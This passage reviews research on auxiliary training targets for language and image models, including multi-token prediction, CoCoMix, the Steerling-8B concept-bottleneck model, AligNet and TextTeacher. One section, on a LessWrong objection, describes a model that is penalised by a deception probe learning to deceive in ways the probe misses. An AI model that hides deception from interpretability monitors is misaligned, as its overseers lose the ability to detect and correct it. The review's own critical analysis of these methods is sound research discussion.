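Teoh traces part of the problem to noise. Let p be a head's early prediction of a token, q the model's own prediction once it has processed everything before that token, and x the token that actually occurs. The training signal for the head depends on

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

The first part pulls the early prediction towards the later one, which draws on more information. The second largely reflects chance in the writer's choice of word, yet it made up about 80% of the signal that reached the shared layers. Removing it raised the average to 57.3 without extra compute. The head then learns by distillation from the model's own later prediction.

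Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, use multi-token prediction, partly because it speeds up the finished model. The extra heads draft the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once and keeps the ones that pass. This made text generation about 1.7 times as fast in Teoh's 1.2-billion-parameter model. CoCoMix's inserted vectors slow generation down.

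A target can also cover a longer stretch of text without specifying each token. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a summary of what comes next. One version predicts which tokens will appear in the next 12 or 100 positions, but not their order. Another uses a second language model that reads the text backwards. Its hidden state summarises everything after the current point, and the main model learns to predict that state.

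They trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The figures below are averages over their six tests of science, mathematics and programming.

| Extra target | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.4 |
| One additional token | 58.1 |
| Words in the next 12 tokens | 58.4 |
| Words in the next 100 tokens | 55.6 |
| Hidden state of the backward model | 60.1 |

The backward model was as large as the main one and trained for as long, so the best result took about twice the computation. The gain was also much smaller in models with three billion parameters, at 0.6 points. Predicting an unordered set of words can take far less computation. Peng and colleagues lowered the loss by having the ordinary output layer predict the next four tokens as a set during the first half of training, which added no parameters.

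A target that takes even less computation comes from the model's own early layers. In *NITP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the last layer to predict the next token's early-layer hidden state. In a model with nine billion parameters, about one billion of them active at a time, this raised the average score on 13 tests from 40.3 to 42.9 with about 2% more computation. The gain depended on which token's state was the target. In a smaller model, predicting the next token's state raised the average on five tests from 21.1 to 23.6, while matching the current token's state lowered it to 18.8.

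This offers another explanation for why CoCoMix's student did worse when it had to predict GPT-2's whole hidden state. That target was the state at the current position, whereas the concept labels depended partly on the actual next token, through the attribution scores. A model may need a target that contains information about what comes next, so the experiment doesn't show that it needs separate concepts to learn from hidden states.

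### The gaps in a small teacher

GPT-2 is a weak teacher for a model ten times its size. Ordinary distillation penalises the student for departing from the teacher's predictions, even when the student is right. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, distilled students fell behind standard ones partway through training, as they began to surpass GPT-2. This was clearest on mathematical web pages, which differ from GPT-2's training text, but CoCoMix kept its advantage on those pages.

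One likely reason is that CoCoMix uses GPT-2 only to choose features, and the student still learns which word comes next from the text itself rather than from GPT-2's predictions. The student can also ignore features that don't help. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the features had almost no weight in the inserted vector. Tack and colleagues think this helped the student disregard poor concepts, but they didn't check whether the ignored features were the poor ones.

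If GPT-2 has no feature for a concept, CoCoMix can't provide a label for it. The student can still learn the concept from ordinary next-token prediction, so the missing label probably just means less help in learning it. The concept loss could also favour the distinctions GPT-2 makes over better ones that a larger model would otherwise learn. The average scores don't rule this out. Testing it would require finding distinctions that GPT-2 misses and checking whether CoCoMix students learn them more slowly than standard models do.

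Tack and colleagues suggest that developers could make models safer by leaving unsafe concepts out of the labels. They did not test this, and it may not be enough, because the unsafe text would still be in the training data and the main loss would still train the student to predict it.

### Whether the features are concepts

*Position* (2025), a paper about using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown things, defines a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have and that words can describe. A feature is interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of one such concept. CoCoMix's training doesn't require its 32,768 features to be interpretable. A feature can become a label because it helps GPT-2 predict a word, even if no one can say what the feature stands for.

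Some of the features have a recognisable meaning. When Tack and colleagues strengthened a feature related to web addresses and gave the student model the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", it continued with a reference to Ticketmaster's website. Strengthening the same feature in GPT-2 also produced a web address, which suggests that the student had learned the feature with the same meaning it has in GPT-2.

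Other examples are less convincing. When the "phone" feature was strengthened and the prompt was "Latent concept modeling is a", GPT-2 wrote about Android devices, but the CoCoMix model wrote about a relational database. Tack and colleagues count this as a success. They show only a handful of examples and don't report how often steering worked, so it is unclear how many features have a stable meaning.

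Researchers can measure how well features match concepts more directly when they know which concepts are in the text. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines concepts that each combine a word with its role in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. Features from the type of autoencoder that CoCoMix uses tracked these concepts less well than features from an autoencoder trained to match them. This is unsurprising, because the first autoencoder had no information about the researchers' concepts.

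ConceptLM's codes are even further from human concepts. Its 12 segments, with 64 codes each, allow 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Every four-token phrase could therefore have its own combination, whereas a human concept groups many phrases together. Liu and colleagues do not try to interpret individual codes.

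An extracted concept doesn't need a name to be a useful target for saving tokens, but the lack of one matters a great deal to a developer who wants to inspect a model or instil a particular value. To instil a value, the developer would first have to find a feature for it and check that the feature means the same thing in different contexts, and the teacher may not have represented the value at all. Developers can avoid that search by starting from concepts with human names, as with Steerling-8B, or by training on human judgements of similarity.

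## Steerling-8B, a language model trained on 33,732 labelled concepts

Steerling-8B starts from concepts that people can name and makes them part of the network. The design goes back to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The first part of the network estimated ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second part calculated the grade from those ten values alone. Trained on about a quarter of the images, this network matched a standard network trained on all of them.

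The saving is large, but the task suited the method. Doctors define the grade mainly by bone spurs and joint narrowing, so labels for these features nearly determine the grade, much as ownership of the board determines the winner in Go. On photographs of 200 bird species, the standard network was somewhat more accurate than the bottleneck networks.

A bottleneck also lets a doctor see which features the network found and correct a wrong one. This is useful only if each value means what its label suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that the values can carry other information too, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a "sports" unit has a value of 0.90 for reports on women's matches and 0.95 for reports on men's. Both values correctly indicate sport, but later layers can use the difference to infer the players'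 gender. The obvious remedies did not fully prevent leakage.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) applies the design to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs is a company that builds models meant to be interpretable from the start. Steerling-8B learned from a catalogue of concepts with names and descriptions, whereas CoCoMix took its labels from GPT-2's internal features.

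### Labelling 11 billion passages

No such catalogue existed for ordinary pretraining text, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of up to about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters then wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk. For example, the tags for a passage about a Mesopotamian farmer god who competes for a goddess included "mesopotamian-mythology" and "goddess-suitors" (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025, *Atlas*).

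The Mistral model produced 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The Mistral model then named the remaining clusters, and Atlas merged near-duplicates until about 33,600 concepts were left. The tag "Goddess-suitors" ended up under "Divine Feminine Figures", a loose fit because the suitors are two male gods. Guide Labs added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for alignment, bringing the total to 33,732.

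Labelling the whole corpus with a 24-billion-parameter model would have taken a lot of compute, so Guide Labs trained a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier on 2.3 million labelled chunks and used it to label all 11 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

The classifier's labels are noticeably worse than the ones it learned from. The Mistral model rated how well concepts fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant weakly present and 3 moderately present. The original labels averaged 3.50, while the classifier's averaged 2.94 on chunks it hadn't trained on. Human ratings of small samples of the earlier labels were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so the true quality may be a little better.

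In a test of the concepts' names, nine annotators read lists of words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks, without seeing its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names of different concepts with similar meanings averaged 2.72. The names therefore seem good, but this study did not test whether concepts were assigned to the right chunks, where the classifier's labels are weaker.

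### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens within a block of 64, using the visible tokens in the block and all the text before the block, instead of always predicting the next token. The concept module also works with next-token prediction, and Guide Labs tested it on smaller models of both kinds.

In a standard model, the hidden state h after the last layer determines a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

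h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts, meaning the 33,732 with labels. The model estimates a value kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies it by a learned vector Kᵢ and adds up the results:

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ.

The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual, ε, is what remains after the first two parts.

Each token's score is linear in h, so it splits into the same parts as h, and the known part splits further into one contribution per concept. When someone asked the model whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

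Some of the unknown concepts also have a recognisable meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Atlas is mostly a catalogue of subjects, and 38% of its concepts belong to science, so unsurprisingly the model needed others.

### Learning from labels for whole chunks

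An Atlas label applies to a chunk and does not show which of its tokens express the concept. Guide Labs therefore combines the values for all the tokens. If kₜ is the value of one concept at token t, then

k_chunk = 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ)

is the probability that the concept appears at least once, treating the tokens as independent. Imagine a chunk of just three tokens, "Never mix bleach", with values for household safety of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then

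k_chunk = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784.

If the chunk has the household safety label, the loss is −log 0.784, or 0.24. If it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.216, or 1.53. When the label is present, raising the value for "bleach" lowers the loss about three times as fast as raising either of the other values. The loss therefore tends to concentrate a concept on the tokens where the model already detects it.

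With real chunks, however, the model can satisfy this loss without finding the right tokens. If a chunk has 150 tokens and each has a value of only 0.01, k_chunk is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 0.78, almost the same as in the example. The loss also treats every missing label as evidence that the concept is absent. Atlas records only the concepts it finds and limits how many it assigns to a chunk, so the loss sometimes penalizes the model for detecting a concept that is present.

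Three further losses complete the training objective, all with a weight of 1 except where the weight of the main loss is fixed:

L = L_main + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep.

L_main is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong tokens. L_rec trains the unknown concepts to supply what the true labels leave out. Its target for û is h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the known part calculated from the labels. L_indep penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat the known ones.

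Early in training, the model's estimates of the concepts are poor. Using them also risks leakage, because if the main loss can adjust the estimates, it will make them encode any information that helps predict a token. Guide Labs therefore replaced the estimates with the true labels all the time at first, and half the time from the middle of pretraining onwards.

Guide Labs tested how the share of true labels affected the concepts in a smaller model. It checked which words each concept's vector made most likely and had the Mistral model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when the share of true labels fell to zero early in training, but reached about 3.7 when true labels were used half the time. The model scored the same on language tasks either way, so Guide Labs could not have learned from those scores that the concepts had lost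 much of their meaning.

### A way around the bottleneck

The residual ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so k̂, û and ε always add up to exactly h. In normal use, the final layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would without a concept module. Unlike the bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' network, Steerling-8B's does not force the model to calculate its answer from the concepts alone.

The contributions would add up to the token's score even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual makes up any difference. Suppose a token's score is 5.0, with 1.0 from known concepts, 3.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the residual. If random numbers replaced the known values and changed their contribution to −2.0, the residual would rise to 3.5 and the total would still be 5.0. For the same reason, an engineer who edits a concept has to keep the residual at its old value, or the recalculated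 residual will cancel the edit.

Training discourages the model from relying on this route by setting parts of the residual to zero at random, at a rate of 10% during pretraining and 30% later, so the model has to use the concepts to carry useful information. In the finished model, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. But this figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it would be high even if most of that share came from the unknown ones.

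Guide Labs also removed the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss was much higher throughout training, and accuracy on a common-sense test levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. This conflicts with an earlier account, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which described a design without a residual and reported that its learning curves almost overlapped with those of standard models.

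Sutton's bitter lesson would predict the later result. The model did worse when all its predictions had to pass through the concepts, even with three unknown concepts for every known one.

### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs describes the penalty from adding the concept module as a small, fixed offset. To measure it, the company trained next-token and diffusion models of different sizes, with and without concepts, at four compute budgets each. The largest budget was 10²⁰ operations for the standard models and about 3.1 × 10²⁰ for those with concepts. The budgets differ because the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model, which would distort comparisons at the lowest budget. In Steerling-8B it makes up about 4%.

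On a rough reading of the plots, the standard diffusion models reached a loss of about 3.4 at 10²⁰ operations. The fitted line for diffusion models with concepts gives about 3.6 for the same compute, and reaches 3.4 only with two to three times as much. The best standard next-token model reached about 2.6, while the best one with concepts reached about 2.8 despite using more compute. At these sizes, the labels made training considerably less efficient.

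It is harder to say whether this disadvantage stays fixed. Guide Labs fitted curves to estimate how fast each kind of model improves with compute, and the lowest loss each kind could reach with unlimited data and parameters.

| Model | Exponent for compute | Lowest possible loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.61 to 1.36 |
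| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 1.00 to 2.10 |

An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁰, or 0.87. In the table, models with concepts improve faster with compute than standard ones. Guide Labs points out that the concept module hurts the smallest models most, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. It doesn't claim that models with concepts would eventually overtake the standard ones, as extrapolating from the table would suggest.

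The same problem makes it hard to establish that the penalty is fixed. The results suggest that it doesn't grow with scale, but they can't show whether it levels off or disappears. The estimates of the best model size are even less stable. With concepts added, their exponent rises from 0.53 to 0.62 for next-token models but falls from 0.63 to 0.50 for diffusion models. An appendix gives the 0.50 figure as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in a table.

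Guide Labs then used the small diffusion models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that the loss of a model with concepts is fairly predictable. Guide Labs did not train a matching model without concepts, so how much the concepts raise the loss at eight billion parameters is unknown.

The models' representations did change in the intended direction. As compute increased, the models predicted the labels more accurately and separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly. Training rewards both directly, so they are weak evidence. The match between a concept's name and the words its vector favours is stronger evidence, because no loss rewarded it during pretraining. This match also improved with compute and reached 3.73 out of 5 at the end of Steerling-8B's pretraining, though the Mistral model that judged it had also named the concepts.

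### Comparison with models trained on more compute

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B is competitive with models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6 on seven tests, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size. It beat LLaMA 2 (48.2) and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model (49.3) but scored far below OLMo 2 (67.3).

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, since the models also differ in their training text, architecture and age. For example, Steerling-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after a final stage of training that included much more mathematics. LLaMA 2 scored 13.1 and DeepSeek 17.4. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B's average is 52.9, slightly below LLaMA 2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6.

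Steerling-8B's place in the table is therefore weak evidence about whether concept labels help or hurt. The labels could make a model somewhat less efficient, and it could still do well because its training text was better. The comparison does show that a model with a concept module can reach a useful level of ability.

### Problems late in pretraining

Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 GPUs and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The loss remained stable, but several other measures got worse. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. Guide Labs attributes this to the diffusion training, which hid a growing share of the text. By the end it hid about 80% of the tokens on average, leaving the model little context to learn from.

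A second problem was that the measured correlation between known and unknown concepts stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the last third. By then the model had fewer true labels and much less visible text. Small trial runs had not shown this rise, so there is reason for caution about the scaling results, which also come from much smaller models.

The model also responded poorly to steering. To steer it towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. For about a third of the concepts, this never activated the corresponding value, however strong the addition was. One part of the network detects a concept, and another stores the vector that expresses it. Pretraining had never trained the detecting part to respond when that vector was added to the hidden states.

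Guide Labs addressed these problems in mid-training, a further stage of 150 billion tokens. It varied the share of text it hid instead of steadily increasing it, added mathematics and code, and gradually stopped supplying true labels. It also limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts so that people would have fewer contributions to inspect. The MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 46.4, and the correlation between known and unknown concepts fell by 19%.

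For steering, Guide Labs used about 400 million tokens labelled individually rather than in chunks. In four short training phases, it added a concept's vector to the hidden states and applied two extra losses. One rewarded the model for detecting the added concept, and the other for giving more probability to words typical of it. The Mistral model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 on quality and on how strongly it expressed the concept. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

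| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering improved, but describing the concept in the prompt had worked about as well before mid-training and had produced better text. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and found a weaker effect. Steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered quality from 1.63 to 1.37. On the scale in Guide Labs' June report, a score of 1 means the concept is present but weak.

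### Suppressing harmful concepts

In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs also used the concepts to make Steerling-8B refuse harmful requests. Without intervention, the model gave harmful responses to 80% of test prompts about weapons, self-harm, manipulation and similar subjects. Guide Labs then either suppressed concepts that were active in harmful responses or copied the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. These interventions reduced the rate to 29%.

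The company compares this favourably with fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of better responses, but the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model, not Steerling-8B. The test also covered only harmful prompts, so a program that refused every question would have scored 0%. Evaluating the intervention also requires testing how often it spoils harmless answers.

The result also does not show that the labels gave the model a better disposition. The intervention works only while someone applies it. Without it, the model answered most of the harmful prompts, so learning thousands of named concepts did not make it refuse on its own. This is a weaker test of teaching values than pretraining with harm tags, because base models often answer harmful prompts and only eight of Steerling-8B's labels concerned alignment.

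Suppression can also have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "Penguin" and "ISBN" became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the vector lowers their scores and subtracting it raised them. The company now subtracts only from the words that the concept makes more likely.

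### Whether the concepts explain the model

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that the method is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signal that people use to look inside it. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, for example, the model may stop deceiving or may learn to deceive in a way the probe misses. The post argues that Steerling-8B could likewise look interpretable even if the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions.

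The comparison with a deception probe is only partly fair. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards recognising what a text contains and never penalises an active harmful concept when the text is harmful, so it doesn't directly train the model to hide such concepts. But the loss does train the concept values to match the labels, whether or not the rest of the network uses those values.

Guide Labs co-founder Julius Adebayo, posting on Hacker News as adebayoj, answered similar doubts from another sceptic. He said that the architecture and the loss force the model to show which concepts were responsible for a passage. In its June report, the company argues more precisely that the concepts are part of the calculation that produces each token's score, so their contributions are exact, and changing a concept changes the score by a predictable amount. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand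 the whole model, and it accepts that leakage could make a concept's description incomplete even when its numerical contribution is correct.

This answers the claim that the concepts have no causal effect, provided that the residual stays fixed during an edit. It doesn't show that the concepts explain the model's decisions, because the concept module comes after all 32 layers, when the model has already done most of the work of understanding a question and forming a response. A large contribution from "Risk and Danger" shows that this direction in the hidden state favoured certain words, but not why the model decided to warn someone about their savings.

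Suppressing every concept named after weapons would remove those concepts' contributions, but instructions for making an explosive also depend on chemistry, quantities and ordinary verbs. Some of that information could remain in the unknown concepts, the residual or known concepts with harmless names. The independence loss would not reliably prevent this, because it detects only linear correlations and does not stop known concepts from carrying extra information.

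Leakage within the known concepts is a particular concern after mid-training. By the end of that stage, true labels no longer replaced any of the model's own estimates, so training on the main loss could lead those estimates to carry any information that helped predict text. The concepts' vectors still favoured suitable words, with an average rating of 3.77, but this doesn't show what else the concepts' values might carry. Researchers could test for leakage by training probes to recover facts unrelated to the labels from the known concepts' values, then removing those facts to see whether the model's answers change.

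## Training on human similarity judgements and descriptions

Every labelled concept in Steerling-8B needed a name. People can also supervise a model without naming concepts, by judging which things are alike. Their judgements guide how similar the model's hidden states are for different inputs.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduced AligNet, the best-known example of this kind of training for image models. Image models are good at close comparisons, such as which two dogs belong to the same breed, but much worse at broad ones. One standard classifier represented lizards much like certain plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

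### Odd one out

The human data comes from a task in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well. The public THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people. But the answers cover only 1,854 pictures, and training an image model directly on them usually made it worse at recognising objects from a single example. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) attributed this to overfitting.

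They therefore used the answers to adjust a teacher model, which could then judge any number of new pictures. The teacher was SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which turns each picture into a list of 1,152 numbers, x. They left SigLIP itself unchanged and learned only an adjustment,

x′ = Wx + b,

that made the similarities between pictures agree with people's choices. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, to protect the close comparisons that SigLIP already made well. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing gives 33%, and people disagree too much for any model to score above about 67%.

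The teacher then judged 10 million triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million. Each triplet had two photographs from one cluster of similar images and one from another. Triplets chosen completely at random worked much less well.

Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a fish and a lime. A model's similarity score S for two pictures is the dot product of their vectors. The probability that a pair belongs together is exp(S) for that pair divided by the sum of exp(S) over all three pairs.

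| Pair | Student's score | Student's probability | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fish | 1.0 | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| Lizard and lime | 2.0 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Fish and lime | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The student pairs the two green things and rejects the fish, while the teacher rejects the lime. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, the loss is

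Σ p·log(p/q) = 0.80.

The gradient for each score is q − p, which is −0.59 for lizard and fish, +0.52 for lizard and lime, and +0.07 for fish and lime. A training step therefore moves the lizard towards the fish and away from the lime. (The real method also divides the student's scores by a constant.) Nothing in the triplet is labelled as an animal, but over millions of triplets the animals end up close together. A second penalty discourages the student's weights from moving far from their original values.

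All of this training happened after pretraining. The main results therefore show that similarity judgements can reorganise a trained image model, but not that they reduce the data needed for pretraining.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one model from random weights on the synthetic judgements alone. It nearly matched the other students on odd-one-out questions and on some tests of broad categories. But it scored about 27% at recognising ImageNet's 1,000 classes from one example each, compared with 56% for a pretrained model of the same size. A model can learn broad groupings well from the judgements, but they contain too little detail to replace ordinary pretraining. Adding them to pretraining as an auxiliary loss would test more directly whether they save data.

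### What the human answers contributed

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority when the three pictures came from three different categories. The middle column is a control, a form of ordinary knowledge distillation in which the student learned from SigLIP without the adjustment to human answers.

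| Student | Original | Unadjusted teacher | Adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2, trained on images only | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| Small SigLIP, trained on images and text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

DINOv2 got worse without the human answers. A single person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The models trained on the human answers scored higher because they had learned something like an average opinion, which individuals differ from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model that handles both text and images, scored 61%.

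The students also became less certain about the questions that people took longer to answer. For the broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18. The gains were smaller when all three pictures came from the same category, and one model did not improve at all.

Better agreement with people came with better performance on other tasks. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The students also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, for example poodles instead of Dalmatians in the class "dog". On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, every model reported in the main paper improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

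However, human judgements account for only a small part of the one-example gains. Most of the improvement also appeared with the unadjusted teacher, so it came from SigLIP and the way the students learned from it. The adjusted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. Human judgements had a much larger effect on how the models grouped things than on how well they performed.

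AligNet also made the students' representations much more alike, although the students had started out quite different. Category names can do this too. In *The role of shared labels and shared experiences in representational alignment*, Mukherjee, Suresh and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of spheres, cubes, cylinders and capsules. Networks that learned the names of the shapes ended up with more similar representations than networks that learned only from triplets, and it mattered less whether they had seen the same pictures. This is a poor test of similarity judgements, though, because the matching picture in each triplet was an exact copy of the target, so a network never had to learn that two different spheres belong together.

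### Describing patterns on a board

Descriptions also contain information about how people group things. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent becomes more human-like when it learns to predict descriptions. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

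The agent played a game on a 4 × 4 board of covered tiles, some red and some white. It had to uncover all the red tiles and as few white ones as possible. If the red tiles usually form a line or a square, a player who expects those shapes will do well.

Kumar and colleagues wanted boards that matched people's expectations, so they showed participants a board with one tile hidden and asked what colour the tile should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile hidden. After many rounds, the boards showed the patterns that people find natural.

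The control boards came from the same procedure, with a neural network in place of the people. The network had learned to predict hidden tiles on the human-made boards with over 99% accuracy, so its boards had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles. But its boards lacked some of the simple patterns that people prefer.

People did better on the human-made boards, but an agent trained only on those boards did better on the machine-made ones, which it had never seen. It had evidently learned the boards' statistics without learning the patterns that people use.

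Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent an auxiliary loss,

L = L_game + c·L_description,

with c at about 0.5. They collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of 500 boards, and a language model turned each description into a list of 768 numbers. L_description is the mean squared error of the agent's attempt to predict those numbers from the partly covered board. The agent never received the descriptions as input.

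Other agents had different targets. One predicted artificial descriptions that listed the row and column of every red tile, and another predicted the board itself. Two predicted the internal representations of DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs to draw each board. One version of DreamCoder had only basic commands such as "move" and "turn left", while the other could also save useful sequences, such as one that draws a U shape, as new commands.

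| Extra target | Boards on which the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | Machine-made |
| Lists of red tiles | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Programs with basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs with saved commands | Human-made |
| People's descriptions | Human-made |

The machine-made boards make this a much better experiment. Learning to predict people's descriptions made the agent better on human-made boards but worse on machine-made ones than the agent with no extra target. If the descriptions had simply given it more to learn from, it should have improved on both, as it did when it predicted the lists of red tiles.

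The evidence for the drop on machine-made boards (p = 0.021) is weaker than the evidence for the improvement (p < 0.0001). The agent without an extra target was also trained with different settings. The agents trained with people's descriptions and with the lists shared the same settings, so comparing them avoids that problem.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the benefit of people's descriptions to abstraction. People write "a U shape" where a list of every red tile would give about seven positions. The list already specifies the board completely, so the descriptions can't have helped by adding facts about it. DreamCoder's saved commands shorten its programs in a similar way. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save commands.

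The programs help to rule out another explanation, that the agent picked up human biases from the language model that encoded the descriptions. The agent still became more human-like when trained with the programs, which involved no language model. People did have some influence on the programs, because DreamCoder found the commands in boards that people had made.

In the earlier work by Lampinen and colleagues, agents that predicted explanations of their choices also changed how they generalised, while their rewards stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues' experiment also measures the harm from a human-like bias, which helps where the world contains the patterns people expect but can hurt where it doesn't.

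### Language from the first training step

AligNet was applied after pretraining, and the board game experiment was tiny. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) used language to guide the training of ordinary-sized image models, starting from random weights. The models learned to classify ImageNet photographs, a common form of pretraining for vision.

A captioning model first described every training photograph. A photograph with the label "giant panda" might get a caption about a panda asleep on a tree stump. A language model shortened the caption to about three words, and a second one, which stayed fixed, turned them into a vector. During training, the image model had to predict this vector as well as the class:

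L = λ·α·L_text + (1 − λ)·L_class.

Here λ is 0.5, and α keeps the two parts of the loss about equally strong. L_text is low when the prediction for each photograph is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and each text is closer to its own photograph's prediction than to the other predictions. After training, the developer discards the part of the model that predicts text, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

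All 15 models that Nauen and colleagues tested improved, most by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The largest gain was 2.7 points, but that model's scores without text varied so much between runs that chance may explain part of the gain. Nauen and colleagues also trained seven of the models further on six other image tasks, without text. The five transformers kept an average advantage of about 0.9 points, while the two older convolutional networks gained nothing or got slightly worse.

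The content of the text mattered. The smallest standard transformer reached 77.5% accuracy without text, 78.3% with full captions, 78.4% with shortened captions and 77.4% with only the class name as text. The class name repeats the label the model already has, whereas a caption can add details such as the tree stump.

A medium-sized transformer reached 79.1% after 100 passes through the data with text, while the standard version reached only 77.6% after 300. That is a large saving in training, although the smallest transformer showed no such saving. Producing the text also takes computation:

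| Step, medium-sized transformer | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Standard training, 300 passes | 154 |
| Training with text, 100 passes | 54 |
| Captioning all the photographs | 69 |
| Shortening the captions | about 1,000 |

If full captions work nearly as well for this model as they did for the smallest one, training and captioning together take about 123 GPU-hours, still less than the longer standard run. Shortening the captions uses enough compute to cancel that reduction when only one model is trained. Nauen and colleagues recommend skipping that step and have published their captions and text vectors for others to reuse.

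The text had most of its effect early. After 10 passes, the representations of a model trained with text were already close to their final state (a distance of 65 on the paper's scale, compared with 450 for a model trained without text). Using text for only the first half of training gave nearly the full benefit. Similarly, the network in the pentomino task needed hints only at the start.

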